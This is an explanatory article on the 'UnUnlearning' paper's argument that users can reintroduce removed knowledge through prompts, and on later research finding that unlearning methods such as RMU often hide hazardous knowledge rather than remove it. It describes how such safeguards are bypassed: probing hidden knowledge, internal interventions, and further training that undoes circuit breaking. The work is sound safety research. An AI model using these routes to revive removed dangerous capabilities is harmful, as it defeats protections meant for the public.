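# The UnUnlearning paper, its reception, and Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez's place in the debate over unlearning for AI safety

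## The argument of the UnUnlearning paper and Ortiz-Jimenez's part in it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or no longer shows the influence of certain training data. The field grew out of privacy law. More recently, researchers have also proposed unlearning as a safety measure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They reason that if a developer removes the knowledge of how to make a biological weapon from a model, nobody can use that model to make one. In June 2024, nine researchers, including first author Ilia Shumailov and fourth author Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez, both of Google DeepMind, disputed this reasoning in a paper called *UnUnlearning*. The nine researchers argued that even after knowledge is perfectly removed, a model can act on it once a user types it back in. They called this "ununlearning".

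### From erasing records to erasing dangerous knowledge

The term "unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang imagined systems that could quickly forget particular data and everything derived from it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early research that followed to the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. A company can easily delete a person's record from its database, but removing the record's influence from a model trained on it is harder, because the model may have memorised the record and nobody can point to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) where it ended up.

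*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem a strict definition. Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both this paper and the later *UnUnlearning*. If a company trains a model on data that include one person's record and then unlearns the record, the distribution of models this procedure produces must be identical to the distribution that training without the record would have produced. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. This is exact unlearning, and the obvious way to achieve it is to discard the model and retrain without the record. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method that splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model for the affected shard.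 On a simple task, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and reduced accuracy by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained network recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Costs like these pushed researchers towards approximate unlearning, which *UnUnlearning* calls "inexact". Here the developer keeps the finished model and adjusts it until it resembles the retrained one. A common definition borrows two small numbers, ε and δ, from the mathematics of privacy. For every set R of possible models it requires

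Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the same again with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact.

Later work applied the term "unlearning" to different targets. Triantafillou and colleagues list toxic language, artistic styles, copyrighted novels and knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. WMDP, a 2024 benchmark for the weapons case, came with an unlearning method called RMU. The developer still gives the method a forget set, meaning examples that show what should go, but these examples now represent a broader concept or body of knowledge. Triantafillou, who is also a co-author of *UnUnlearning*, illustrates the difference with a model that learns to recognise shapes. If the developer removes two circles from the training data and retrains, the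 new model still recognises circles because plenty of others remain. That outcome is fine for a privacy request, since the law concerned only those two records, but it is a failure when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore propose to call the removal of specific examples "untraining", and to reserve "unlearning" for matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept.

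Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data. They argue that a request to forget a subject is a request for a policy, because somebody has to decide what the subject includes. For example, somebody must decide whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Both papers came out two years after *UnUnlearning*, whose argument holds under either definition because it assumes the most complete removal anyone could ask for.

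### Why exact unlearning is not enough

In-context learning is a model's ability to use facts or instructions in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a user can paste in the rules of an invented card game and start playing it with the model at once. Content filtering blocks certain queries to a model, or certain answers from it, while it is in use, whereas unlearning changes the model's weights before release.

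Shumailov and colleagues address what they call content regulation, a developer's aim of making a model unable to do something impermissible. Their argument rests on four premises.

1. The rule concerns what the model can do. A developer removes weapons knowledge so that nobody gets help with weapons, and help that draws on the prompt breaks the rule just as badly as help that draws on the weights.
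2. No removal can do better than a model that never saw the data. Exact unlearning reaches that standard by definition, so it is the most that any unlearning method can offer.
3. The basic facts behind the impermissible knowledge have to stay, because permitted tasks need them. A model with no microbiology is no use to a medical student.
4. A user can define the removed concept out of those basic facts in the prompt, and a model that is good at in-context learning will then work with the definition.

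Exact unlearning therefore cannot enforce the rule by itself. Whatever the developer did in training, the model's inputs and outputs still have to be monitored during use.

The paper uses the example of Tiger and Zebra. Suppose that a model recognises both from simpler features, such as ears, a tail, stripes, and a cat-like or horse-like build, and the developer has to remove Tiger but keep Zebra. Exact unlearning means retraining the model on data without any tigers, which leaves it with no concept of a tiger. It still has the concept of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses, and of a cat-like build, because other cats are permitted. If a user then writes in the prompt that a tiger is a large, cat-like animal with stripes, describes such an animal, and asks whether it is a tiger, the model has what it needs to answer yes, with no change to its weights. The developer could try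 to prevent this by removing stripes too, but the model would then lose Zebra, which it was allowed to keep.

Shumailov and colleagues put the same thought into a formula:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

M is the original model and M̂ ("M-hat") is the model after unlearning. X̂ is an input that calls for the removed knowledge, such as the question about the tiger. "Prompt" is the text in which the user reintroduces that knowledge, the plus sign joins this text to the question, and ≈ means that the two outputs are close. So the unlearned model, given the prompt and the question, answers about as well as the original model did from the question alone. This can happen even if the unlearning worked and M̂ can't answer the question without the prompt.

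Prompts can also suppress knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, includes methods that leave the weights alone and add text to the input so that the model behaves as if it had forgotten something. If prompts can do this, it is not very surprising that they can also introduce knowledge into a model's behaviour.

How much the formula proves depends on how long the prompt has to be. If the user has to paste in a complete set of instructions for the model to repeat, the formula holds but the user gains nothing. If a sentence or two of definition is enough for the model to do skilled work that the user could never have done alone, removing the knowledge has added very little safety. The tiger example is close to the second case, because its definition is short and every part of it is common knowledge. Dangerous subjects may be harder to define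 this way. Some of what makes them dangerous is probably general science in an unusual combination, which fits the third premise well, while some is particular detail that no amount of general science in the prompt would reconstruct. *UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, so it doesn't measure how much of the danger is of each kind, and its fourth premise rests on the observation that modern models are good at in-context learning. Later researchers tested parts of this.

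The paper also leaves privacy aside, which makes sense given its argument. Nobody can work out a stranger's telephone number from basic facts, and a user who types the number into the prompt already has it. Exact unlearning can therefore still protect privacy, its original purpose.

### What filtering can and cannot add

The premises show that unlearning falls short, but not that filtering succeeds, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that filters have limits too. A filter has to judge text, and people can disguise a request or split it into questions that each look innocent. Yoon and colleagues class filters among "inference-time interventions", which leave the model's weights unchanged, so when a filter misses a request, only the model's own abilities limit the response. This is a reason to read the UnUnlearning paper's conclusion as a case for filtering in addition to unlearning, since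 a model that needs a description before it can help at least requires somebody able to write one.

The paper also concedes that to forbid a topic, a developer has to know in advance which harms could come out of it. The tiger example shows why this is hard, because stripes look harmless until somebody combines them with the rest. Filtering has the same problem, since whoever writes the filter must also decide where the forbidden area begins. A refusal can also inform an attacker, because someone who asks about twenty neighbouring subjects and is refused on one of them learns which one matters.

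Ununlearning also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Before any unlearning, a developer whose model gives dangerous help has trained the dangerous knowledge into it, so blame is fairly easy to trace. After exact unlearning, the developer can truthfully reply that the model did not have the knowledge. The user supplied what was missing, and the model's reasoning made it usable. Shumailov and colleagues ask who is responsible in that case. The developer has complied if the rule is about what the model contains, but not if it is about what the model can do, which is where their argument began. The user's role in starting the process does not obviously make the developer compliant in the second case.

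### Ortiz-Jimenez and the editing of weights

Ortiz-Jimenez (papers usually drop the accent from Jiménez) came to the paper from research on changing models after training. His website describes his field as responsible AI, and says he is particularly interested in how edits to a model's weights affect its behaviour. He studied telecommunications engineering in Madrid and electrical engineering in Delft, then took a doctorate in machine learning at EPFL in Lausanne under Pascal Frossard. According to his CV, he became a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London in January 2024, about five months before *UnUnlearning* appeared. He was still at the company in October 2025, when *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) named him as a core contributor to Google's system for putting invisible watermarks in AI-generated pictures. Shumailov and Jamie Hayes, another co-author of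 *UnUnlearning*, also worked on that system.

His best-known work on weights concerns task arithmetic, a technique from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Start with a pretrained model whose weights are θ_pre. Train it further on one task, which gives new weights θ_ft. The task vector is the difference,

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

a long list of numbers recording how far each weight moved. Adding τ to the original weights gives the model the skill. Subtracting it, usually after scaling by some factor λ, gives weights θ_pre − λτ and makes the model worse at the task than it was to begin with. Ilharco and colleagues used this to make a language model less toxic. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little damage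 to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They already described such subtraction as forgetting or "unlearning".

It was unclear why this should work, since a neural network's weights all act together and pushing them away from one task might be expected to damage every other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied the question in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and presented the work, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, as a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that CLIP does not fit one existing explanation, that further training moves the weights so little that the model responds almost linearly and adding vectors simply adds their effects. They argued that task arithmetic instead requires a property they named weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own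 task. Pretraining produces this property, and in models that started from random weights, adding task vectors did no better than chance.

They then found a way to strengthen it. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights,

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ) = f(x; θ_pre) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ_pre),

where x is an input, f is the network's output, and ∇f records how that output responds to a small change in each weight. They did the further training on this linearised model and took the task vectors from there. In the smallest CLIP model they tested, average accuracy on eight target tasks stood at 48.4% before any editing. Subtracting an ordinary task vector brought it down to 24.0%, and subtracting a linearised one brought it down to 10.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, which had been 63.4%, ended up at 60.7% and 60.8%. The linearised version forgot far more,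 then, at the same small price.

These experiments measured accuracy on images. They did not involve dangerous knowledge, and they don't show whether a description in a prompt could restore a lost ability. A perfect version of the method would produce the model that *UnUnlearning* assumes at the outset, one that no longer knows about tigers but still knows about zebras. Researchers later adopted task vectors for unlearning. Ren and colleagues list task arithmetic among the methods that aim to remove knowledge rather than suppress it, and researchers were still refining the idea in 2026. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on subtracting a task vector for the forget set, and *Unmerge* (2026) describes a method that learns which part of an already merged vector to subtract.

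Ortiz-Jimenez's individual contribution to *UnUnlearning* is not documented. ML Anthology's list of his conference and journal papers, which runs to 2025, includes several on merging models and one on watermarks, but not this one. The argument belongs to all nine authors, and there is no evidence that Ortiz-Jimenez was its main source, although he specializes in weight editing and the paper concerns the limits of that method.

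## Dangerous knowledge that unlearning hides instead of removing

*UnUnlearning* assumes that the model has really lost the dangerous knowledge, but most tested unlearning methods probably don't achieve this. An unlearned model can give dangerous help either because the knowledge is still in its weights and unlearning only kept the model from using it, or because the knowledge is gone and the user has typed it back in. In the tiger example, a model with hidden knowledge still has the concept of a tiger, so a user who gets past the unlearning can learn about tigers without knowing anything about them beforehand. If the model has lost the concept, the user must already be able to describe a tiger.

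Extracting hidden knowledge and ununlearning look alike from outside, because in both cases the model fails a question, the user changes the prompt, and the model answers. Even specialists can easily conflate them. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) cite Shumailov and colleagues alongside studies that extracted unlearned knowledge from language models through their inputs, although ununlearning extracts nothing from the model.

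### What WMDP measures

Much of the evidence on hidden knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of four-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues built it for more than $200,000 and described it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An early version had 4,157 questions. The version that later researchers use has 3,668, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), and comes with separate collections of text to forget and text to retain.

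The WMDP questions are proxies because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science that a model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell. The highest is actual instructions for a weapon, which the benchmark leaves out. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. Each question covers knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues hope that removing the middle level will also remove most of the highest.

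Li and colleagues argued that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires. But they thought a low score meant that the model probably lacked the knowledge to help build one. The safety case for unlearning depends on this second inference, which holds only if the model scores badly because it doesn't know the answers.

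### RMU as a filter inside the model

Li and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would outlast a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that tricks a model out of its trained refusals. A model that merely refuses still has the knowledge to give away once the trick works, whereas an unlearned model should have nothing to give. Their early version used a method called CUT, which pushes the model's activations (the numbers passing through it as it reads) in a chosen direction whenever the text is hazardous. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes them towards random noise instead. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

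L = ‖h(x_f) − n‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is a text from the forget set and x_r is a harmless text from the retain set. h gives the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ gives those at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The vector n is random noise, drawn once and then fixed. The double bars measure distance, and α sets how much weight harmless text gets.

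- ‖h(x_f) − n‖² is small when every hazardous text produces nearly the same meaningless activations, so that the later layers have little to work with.
- ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖² is small when the model processes harmless text just as it did before. Without this part, the cheapest solution would be to turn everything into noise and ruin the model.

Barez and colleagues describe a version that applies the noise after the eighth layer. They also report that later researchers found the method can fail if the noise vector is shorter than the activations it should replace, so its length may have to adapt to theirs.

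In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that CUT significantly lowered scores on WMDP while mostly preserving scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. They also reported that the attacks they tried did not recover the knowledge. They took these results as a sign that unlearning could be a practical way to reduce misuse, and recommended it as one safeguard among several.

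But neither part of the RMU loss refers to any fact. The loss rewards scrambled activations on hazardous text, which a model can produce without losing any knowledge, by recognising the subject and adding noise. This seems to be much of what happens, as Barez and colleagues discuss a finding that a significant share of the effect of such methods comes from noise injected when the model detects harmful text, rather than from direct removal of the knowledge.

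If so, RMU works partly like a content filter inside the model. This is an advantage for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they can build this filter into the weights but cannot make users run a separate one. However, it protects only while it is intact and recognises the subject, and the knowledge remains in the model for anyone who gets past it.

A method that hides knowledge might obstruct ununlearning better than one that removes it. A mechanism that reacts to the subject of a text may react the same way whether the dangerous content comes from the weights or from the user, so pasting a description of a forbidden technique into the prompt could also set off the noise. Exact unlearning leaves behind nothing that would react. The same reasoning applies to circuit breaking, a related technique that scrambles a model's processing when it encounters harmful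 material. This is a reason not to dismiss suppression as a failure, although a developer who relies on it should describe it as suppression.

### The evidence from November 2026

In 2024, soon after WMDP appeared, Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger both showed that supposedly unlearned knowledge could resurface. Barez and colleagues concluded from such work that many unlearning methods mask a capability but leave the underlying patterns in the network largely untouched. In June 2026, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* similarly concluded that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal, and found the same pattern in two model families, Qwen and Gemma.

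Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide the most detailed look inside unlearned models so far in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Anthropic published on November 23. They examined models that other researchers had unlearned and released, to see what had happened to the knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

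According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 questions of WMDP-cyber in two ways. In the usual test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. Some of the models got close to 25% right, the score expected from blind guessing, so by that standard their unlearning had succeeded. In the other test, the researchers removed the letters and compared the probability that the model gave to the full text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, even though they had stopped choosing the right letter.

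This measure has limits. Ranking a correct answer above three wrong ones takes less knowledge than producing it unprompted, and much less than carrying out an attack. A model that had never seen the hacking texts might also rank some correct answers first, using only general knowledge of computers. A strict test would compare the unlearned model with such a model, since exact unlearning defines success that way, but this comparison is expensive for large language models.

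Stronger evidence comes from tests on two of the methods. 新智元 reports that the researchers intervened inside the models and raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. The intervention did not teach the models any cybersecurity, so the knowledge must have been there already. The starting figures were below half, which suggests that a model can do badly on the ranking test and still have kept most of what it knew, so the count of 14 may well be too low.

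Shone and Dunlap found two main kinds of hiding. One resembles a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's internal processing. This fits the earlier account of RMU as a detector with noise attached. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test were of this kind, so choosing a method by its score can favor one that hides knowledge instead of removing it.

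The other kind blocks the answer before the model can give it. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, and in these models the correct answer seems to form about halfway through before the last layers suppress it. 新智元 lists four methods that work this way: NPO, SimNPO, TAR and gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the texts in the forget set less likely. The blocking comes from neurons that are normally active on all sorts of text. Unlearning had raised their activity by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of hundreds under TAR. This change is crude and has no obvious connection to any particular fact about hacking.

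A week later, Microsoft published a study that used harmless knowledge that was easy to control. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested one small model on facts about fictional authors. Such a model can appear to have forgotten a fact on standard tests, but the researchers often recovered it with more demanding ones, in up to 84.3% of cases according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, and one small model is weak evidence about the largest ones. Using fictional authors does remove one doubt about the WMDP results, though. Nobody can work out an invented person's life from general knowledge, so a model that gives the right details has almost certainly kept them from training.

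Researchers have been slow to change how they measure success. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), also from November, still treats lower accuracy on WMDP as stronger forgetting and presents a near-chance result as an achievement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), from the same month, compares its method with RMU largely on the same basis. Either method may remove more than its predecessors did, but multiple-choice accuracy can't establish that. Barez and colleagues had already asked for tests of whether forgotten knowledge stays inaccessible under deliberate attack and in new contexts.

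### What better removal would leave unsolved

In principle, removing the knowledge properly would address all of these criticisms, and some researchers are working on this. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. It proposes moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts that the developer can then remove. Earlier work confined a capability to chosen parts of a model from the start, but this required training the model from scratch.

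If such a method worked perfectly, the remaining model would rank correct answers no better than one never trained on text about hacking, and no attack could recover the removed knowledge. This would satisfy the critics of RMU, but Shumailov and colleagues' objection would still apply. The model would retain the general science at the bottom of the WMDP scale, as Li and colleagues intended, and a user could build on it.

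Even if ununlearning proved impractical for dangerous skills, the 14 models would still contain the knowledge their developers tried to delete, so the failures of RMU and its successors are not evidence for *UnUnlearning*. A fair test of its claim needs a model that never had the knowledge and a user who supplies it.

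## How later papers used, tested and answered the argument

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues came close to such a test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), published fourteen months after *UnUnlearning*. They trained language models from scratch on data without texts about dangerous biology, then supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt. Most other researchers who cite *UnUnlearning* engage with it less, and at least one group cites it for something it doesn't show. None of the researchers discussed here denies that a prompt can bring removed knowledge back, but they disagree about how much this matters and whether changing the weights can prevent it.

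### What other researchers cite the paper for

Some citations are very brief. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) mentions the UnUnlearning paper when reporting doubts about whether unlearning is ready for practical use. Its own experiments concern hidden knowledge. One method it tested, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know, lowered the probability of correct answers about famous people by 58% on plain questions but by only 5% on multiple-choice ones. *RA²* (October 2026), on how to unlearn a subject without damaging neighbouring ones, lists the UnUnlearning paper in its references.

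Barez and colleagues cite the paper among studies of extraction, but the citation would have fit better in a later part of their own paper, where they make a similar argument without it. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge interact. For example, a developer may remove one route for making a chemical, and the model may derive another from the chemistry it retains. In this version of the argument, the user doesn't have to put anything dangerous in the prompt, because the model already has all the knowledge it needs.

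*critique of machine unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the same idea in logical terms. Suppose a model knows A and B, which together imply C. A developer who wants to remove C can remove A or B, but permitted tasks may need them. Disabling the model's ability to draw inferences would ruin it. The remaining option is to make that ability fail for A and B but work everywhere else. The post's author expects this to be hard because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and such an exception is not simple. The likely result is either a shallow patch that users can get around or a badly damaged model.

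Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, cite Shumailov and colleagues for the point about recombination and extend it to pretraining data filtering, which leaves documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data. A model that never read those documents may still derive their contents from harmless ones. But Siddiqui and colleagues reject the conclusion that removal is futile. Most attackers have limited time, money and skill, so making a capability harder to obtain protects against many of them, even if a determined expert gets through. Shumailov and colleagues had questioned whether unlearning has a long-term future as the main tool for regulating content. Eleni Triantafillou co-wrote both papers, so at least one of the nine who wrote the earlier paper did not take its argument as a reason to abandon removal.

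Several of the others also kept working on the subject. Shumailov, Hayes, Triantafillou, Papernot and Jagielski all co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), which examines the gap between what policymakers want from unlearning and what it can deliver. Ortiz-Jimenez did not co-write that paper or the two that Triantafillou co-wrote in 2026.

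### Removing examples and removing a concept

The other of those two papers, by Triantafillou and colleagues, cites *UnUnlearning* on the inherent limits of removing knowledge after training but treats those limits as out of scope. Its distinction between untraining and unlearning still helps show how far *UnUnlearning*'s argument applies.

Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. The two goals then have different reference models:

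- Untraining should produce a model like A(D∖S), trained on everything except the examples in S.
- Unlearning should produce a model like A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every example in D of the concept that S illustrates.

An unlearning algorithm usually receives only S, because nobody can list every example of a concept in a large collection of text. It therefore has to generalise from the examples in S to the rest, much as ordinary learning does. If S contains every example, the two goals are the same.

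Suppose that D contains ten thousand photographs of tigers and S contains a single ordinary one, called x. Triantafillou and colleagues use an existing measure of how far a model has memorised such an example:

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained on D labels x correctly] − Pr[a model trained on D without x labels x correctly]

For an ordinary tiger, both probabilities are close to one, since the model can learn the same thing from the other 9,999 photographs. The score is therefore close to zero, and untraining changes the model very little, because the original is already a good approximation to A(D∖S). The model still recognises tigers without any help from the prompt. A strange photograph, such as a tiger labelled "chair", would have a high score, and untraining it would change the model noticeably.

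Unlearning requires much more. The model A(D∖S_full) was trained without any examples of tigers, so it is the model Shumailov and colleagues had in mind. But D∖S_full still contains the zebras and house cats, so a user can define a tiger for this model just as before.

The developer also could not easily remove the ability to learn from a prompt, known as in-context learning. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts that a well-defined part of the data teaches. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in a picture, which a model can learn from almost any example. In-context learning is probably also a general ability. If so, a developer could not remove it by leaving out some set of documents and still keep the model's other abilities.

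One could reply that none of this is a failure of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues accept that a model retrained without certain data may still answer questions about that data, for instance because the same facts appear elsewhere in the training set. They think a developer who wants the model not to answer, regardless of where its knowledge comes from, is enforcing a policy and should use other methods and tests. This reply keeps the definition of unlearning but gives up the claim that unlearning regulates content, which Shumailov and colleagues set out to refute.

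### A test on models that never learned the material

Before *Deep Ignorance*, researchers who tried to recover forgotten knowledge mostly worked with models that had once learned it. Four months before *UnUnlearning*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books (*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, 2024). They could consistently extract above-baseline knowledge of the books, and they found that some of it was still present inside the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related test, in-context relearning, in which the tester adds text such as a summary of a book to the prompt. If the model retains some knowledge of the book, the result is hard to interpret, because a correct answer may come from the summary or from knowledge that the summary helped the model recover.

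Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised a similar problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They showed that some evaluations put so much new information into a model that they may teach it the subject again, in which case a correct answer does not show that the unlearning failed. They advise testers to add as little information as possible. Someone testing ununlearning can't follow this advice, because the added information is the attack, but they can start with a model that has no memory of the subject to revive.

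O'Brien and colleagues built several such models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They listed key terms from the biology texts that come with WMDP. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A looser version passed some of the flagged documents to a second model and kept those it classified as harmless. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

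O'Brien and colleagues had to correct the WMDP biology benchmark before using it to test the models' knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. They excluded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version that never shows the choices side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and they had no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They also regained much less of the knowledge than models with other safeguards do when trained further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter removed. The filter will have missed some relevant documents and discarded some harmless ones, but these models are still a reasonable approximation to A(D∖S_full), and much better for this purpose than models in which the knowledge is only suppressed.

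O'Brien and colleagues then tested the claim that "LLMs do not necessarily need to know harmful information to provide it", for which they cite Shumailov and colleagues. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP texts and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They instructed it to write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models on these questions twice, once without the abstracts ("closed-book") and once with them ("open-book").

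The filtered models did well on the open-book exam, where the prompt included the relevant paragraph, even though they had remained ignorant of the material through a great deal of further training. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt. No defence, however, withstood an attack that combined further training with abstracts in the prompt.

This is good evidence that a model can use dangerous knowledge it never learned, but weaker evidence for the most important part of the argument, because the abstract contained the answer and the model only had to find it. The tiger example requires the model to apply a definition to a new case. Shumailov and colleagues also describe a harder example, in which a user explains what a bomb is under another name and the model works out a recipe from its remaining knowledge of chemistry. A test of that claim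 would supply only general science and ask questions that take several steps to answer. If the *Deep Ignorance* models failed that test, the result would provide little evidence about the strongest current models, which are far better at reasoning.

### Whether the user gains anything

O'Brien and colleagues add the reservation, in a footnote, that a user who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model, so the model probably offers little uplift, meaning ability beyond what the user already had. The same reservation applies to ununlearning in general, since a user who can type in the dangerous knowledge must already have it.

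This reply is correct for the open-book exam almost by design, because the questions were supposed to be trivial for a layperson with the abstract. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the passage and the model with people who have only the passage. The exam instead compared models with and without the passage, and it involved no human participants.

The reply is weaker when the model finds the material itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI agents often have web search tools. A person could run the same searches, but a novice may not know what to look for or which of fifty papers to trust. An agent could read all fifty and pick out the relevant one, which the novice perhaps could not do.

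The claim that the user already had the information also fails when the user supplies the parts and the model puts them together. In the terms of the LessWrong post, someone can paste in A and B without noticing that they imply C, or can paste in A alone because the model still knows B. Either way, the user already had what they pasted in, but not C. Something similar happens when a person has a technical paper but cannot follow it. If the model explains the method, adapts it to other equipment and suggests why the last attempt failed, the user has gained a good deal, even though the paper was in the prompt.

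Removal can still be useful despite these cases. An agent that has never read about a field will presumably be worse at judging its papers and noticing mistakes than one that has read widely in it. A filtered model may therefore provide real uplift, but less than an unfiltered one would. Siddiqui and colleagues defend this kind of partial benefit. The open-book exam was too easy to show how large the difference is.

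### Doing better than a model that never learned

The results for circuit breaking count more strongly against the argument itself. Shumailov and colleagues' second premise is that no removal method can do better than never training the model on the data. They infer that ununlearning can only be a bigger problem for imperfect methods. But in *Deep Ignorance*, models that had never seen the data used the abstracts, while models with circuit breaking mostly could not.

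This is because of how circuit breaking works. RMU pushes the activations on harmful text towards noise, whereas circuit breaking uses small trained additions at several layers to turn them at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information in them. As with RMU, a passage in the prompt can trigger this change in the activations, which does not occur in a model that never learned the subject.

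Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found the same effect in ordinary unlearning methods, though they were looking for something else. They applied six methods to two models that had learned facts about fictional authors, then asked about those authors with the relevant fact in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. The RMU model scored below 0.05 out of 1. When asked about a novelist from Kuwait, with the answer supplied, it produced a long string of the syllable "den".

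Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect. They cite Shumailov and colleagues for the danger that an adversary may restore knowledge through the prompt, but they are concerned with harmless material such as copyrighted chapters and personal records. A company may have to delete a customer's records from its model, and the customer may later paste those records into a prompt and ask for help with them. Peng and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards the unlearned model for answering as the original would when both have the passage. In the notation of *UnUnlearning*, the term aims at

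M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(prompt + X̂),

which is very near the condition that Shumailov and colleagues warn about. For the three methods they modified, the average score with the passage rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Scores without the passage changed by only two or three percentage points.

A developer can therefore decide, at least for simple facts, whether a model that fails to recall a fact can still use it when a prompt supplies it. Retraining without the data leaves the model able to do so. Such retraining remains the upper limit on how completely a developer can remove knowledge, but other methods can do more to prevent a model from acting on it, so the second premise holds only for removal. The claim that imperfect methods must be more open to ununlearning is wrong for RMU and circuit breaking.

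This weakens the main conclusion of *UnUnlearning* less than it weakens the premise. The paper's definition of content filtering allows the filter to be part of the model, and the paper calls for some way to limit a model's reasoning whatever the prompt contains. Circuit breaking attempts this, and it resembles the third option in the LessWrong post, an inference ability with an exception built in.

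The post's author predicted that such exceptions would be shallow or damaging, and the results show signs of both. The string of "den" is damage, and a model that reacted like this to virology would be useless to a doctor who pasted in a paper about a vaccine. The exceptions also seem shallow, because O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do such training, even by accident. The open-book exam was also a fairly easy case for circuit breaking, because its passages were scientific abstracts in the field's usual vocabulary. A user who described the bomb in everyday words and under another name would give the model much less to react to.

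## What the argument means for regulators and AI developers

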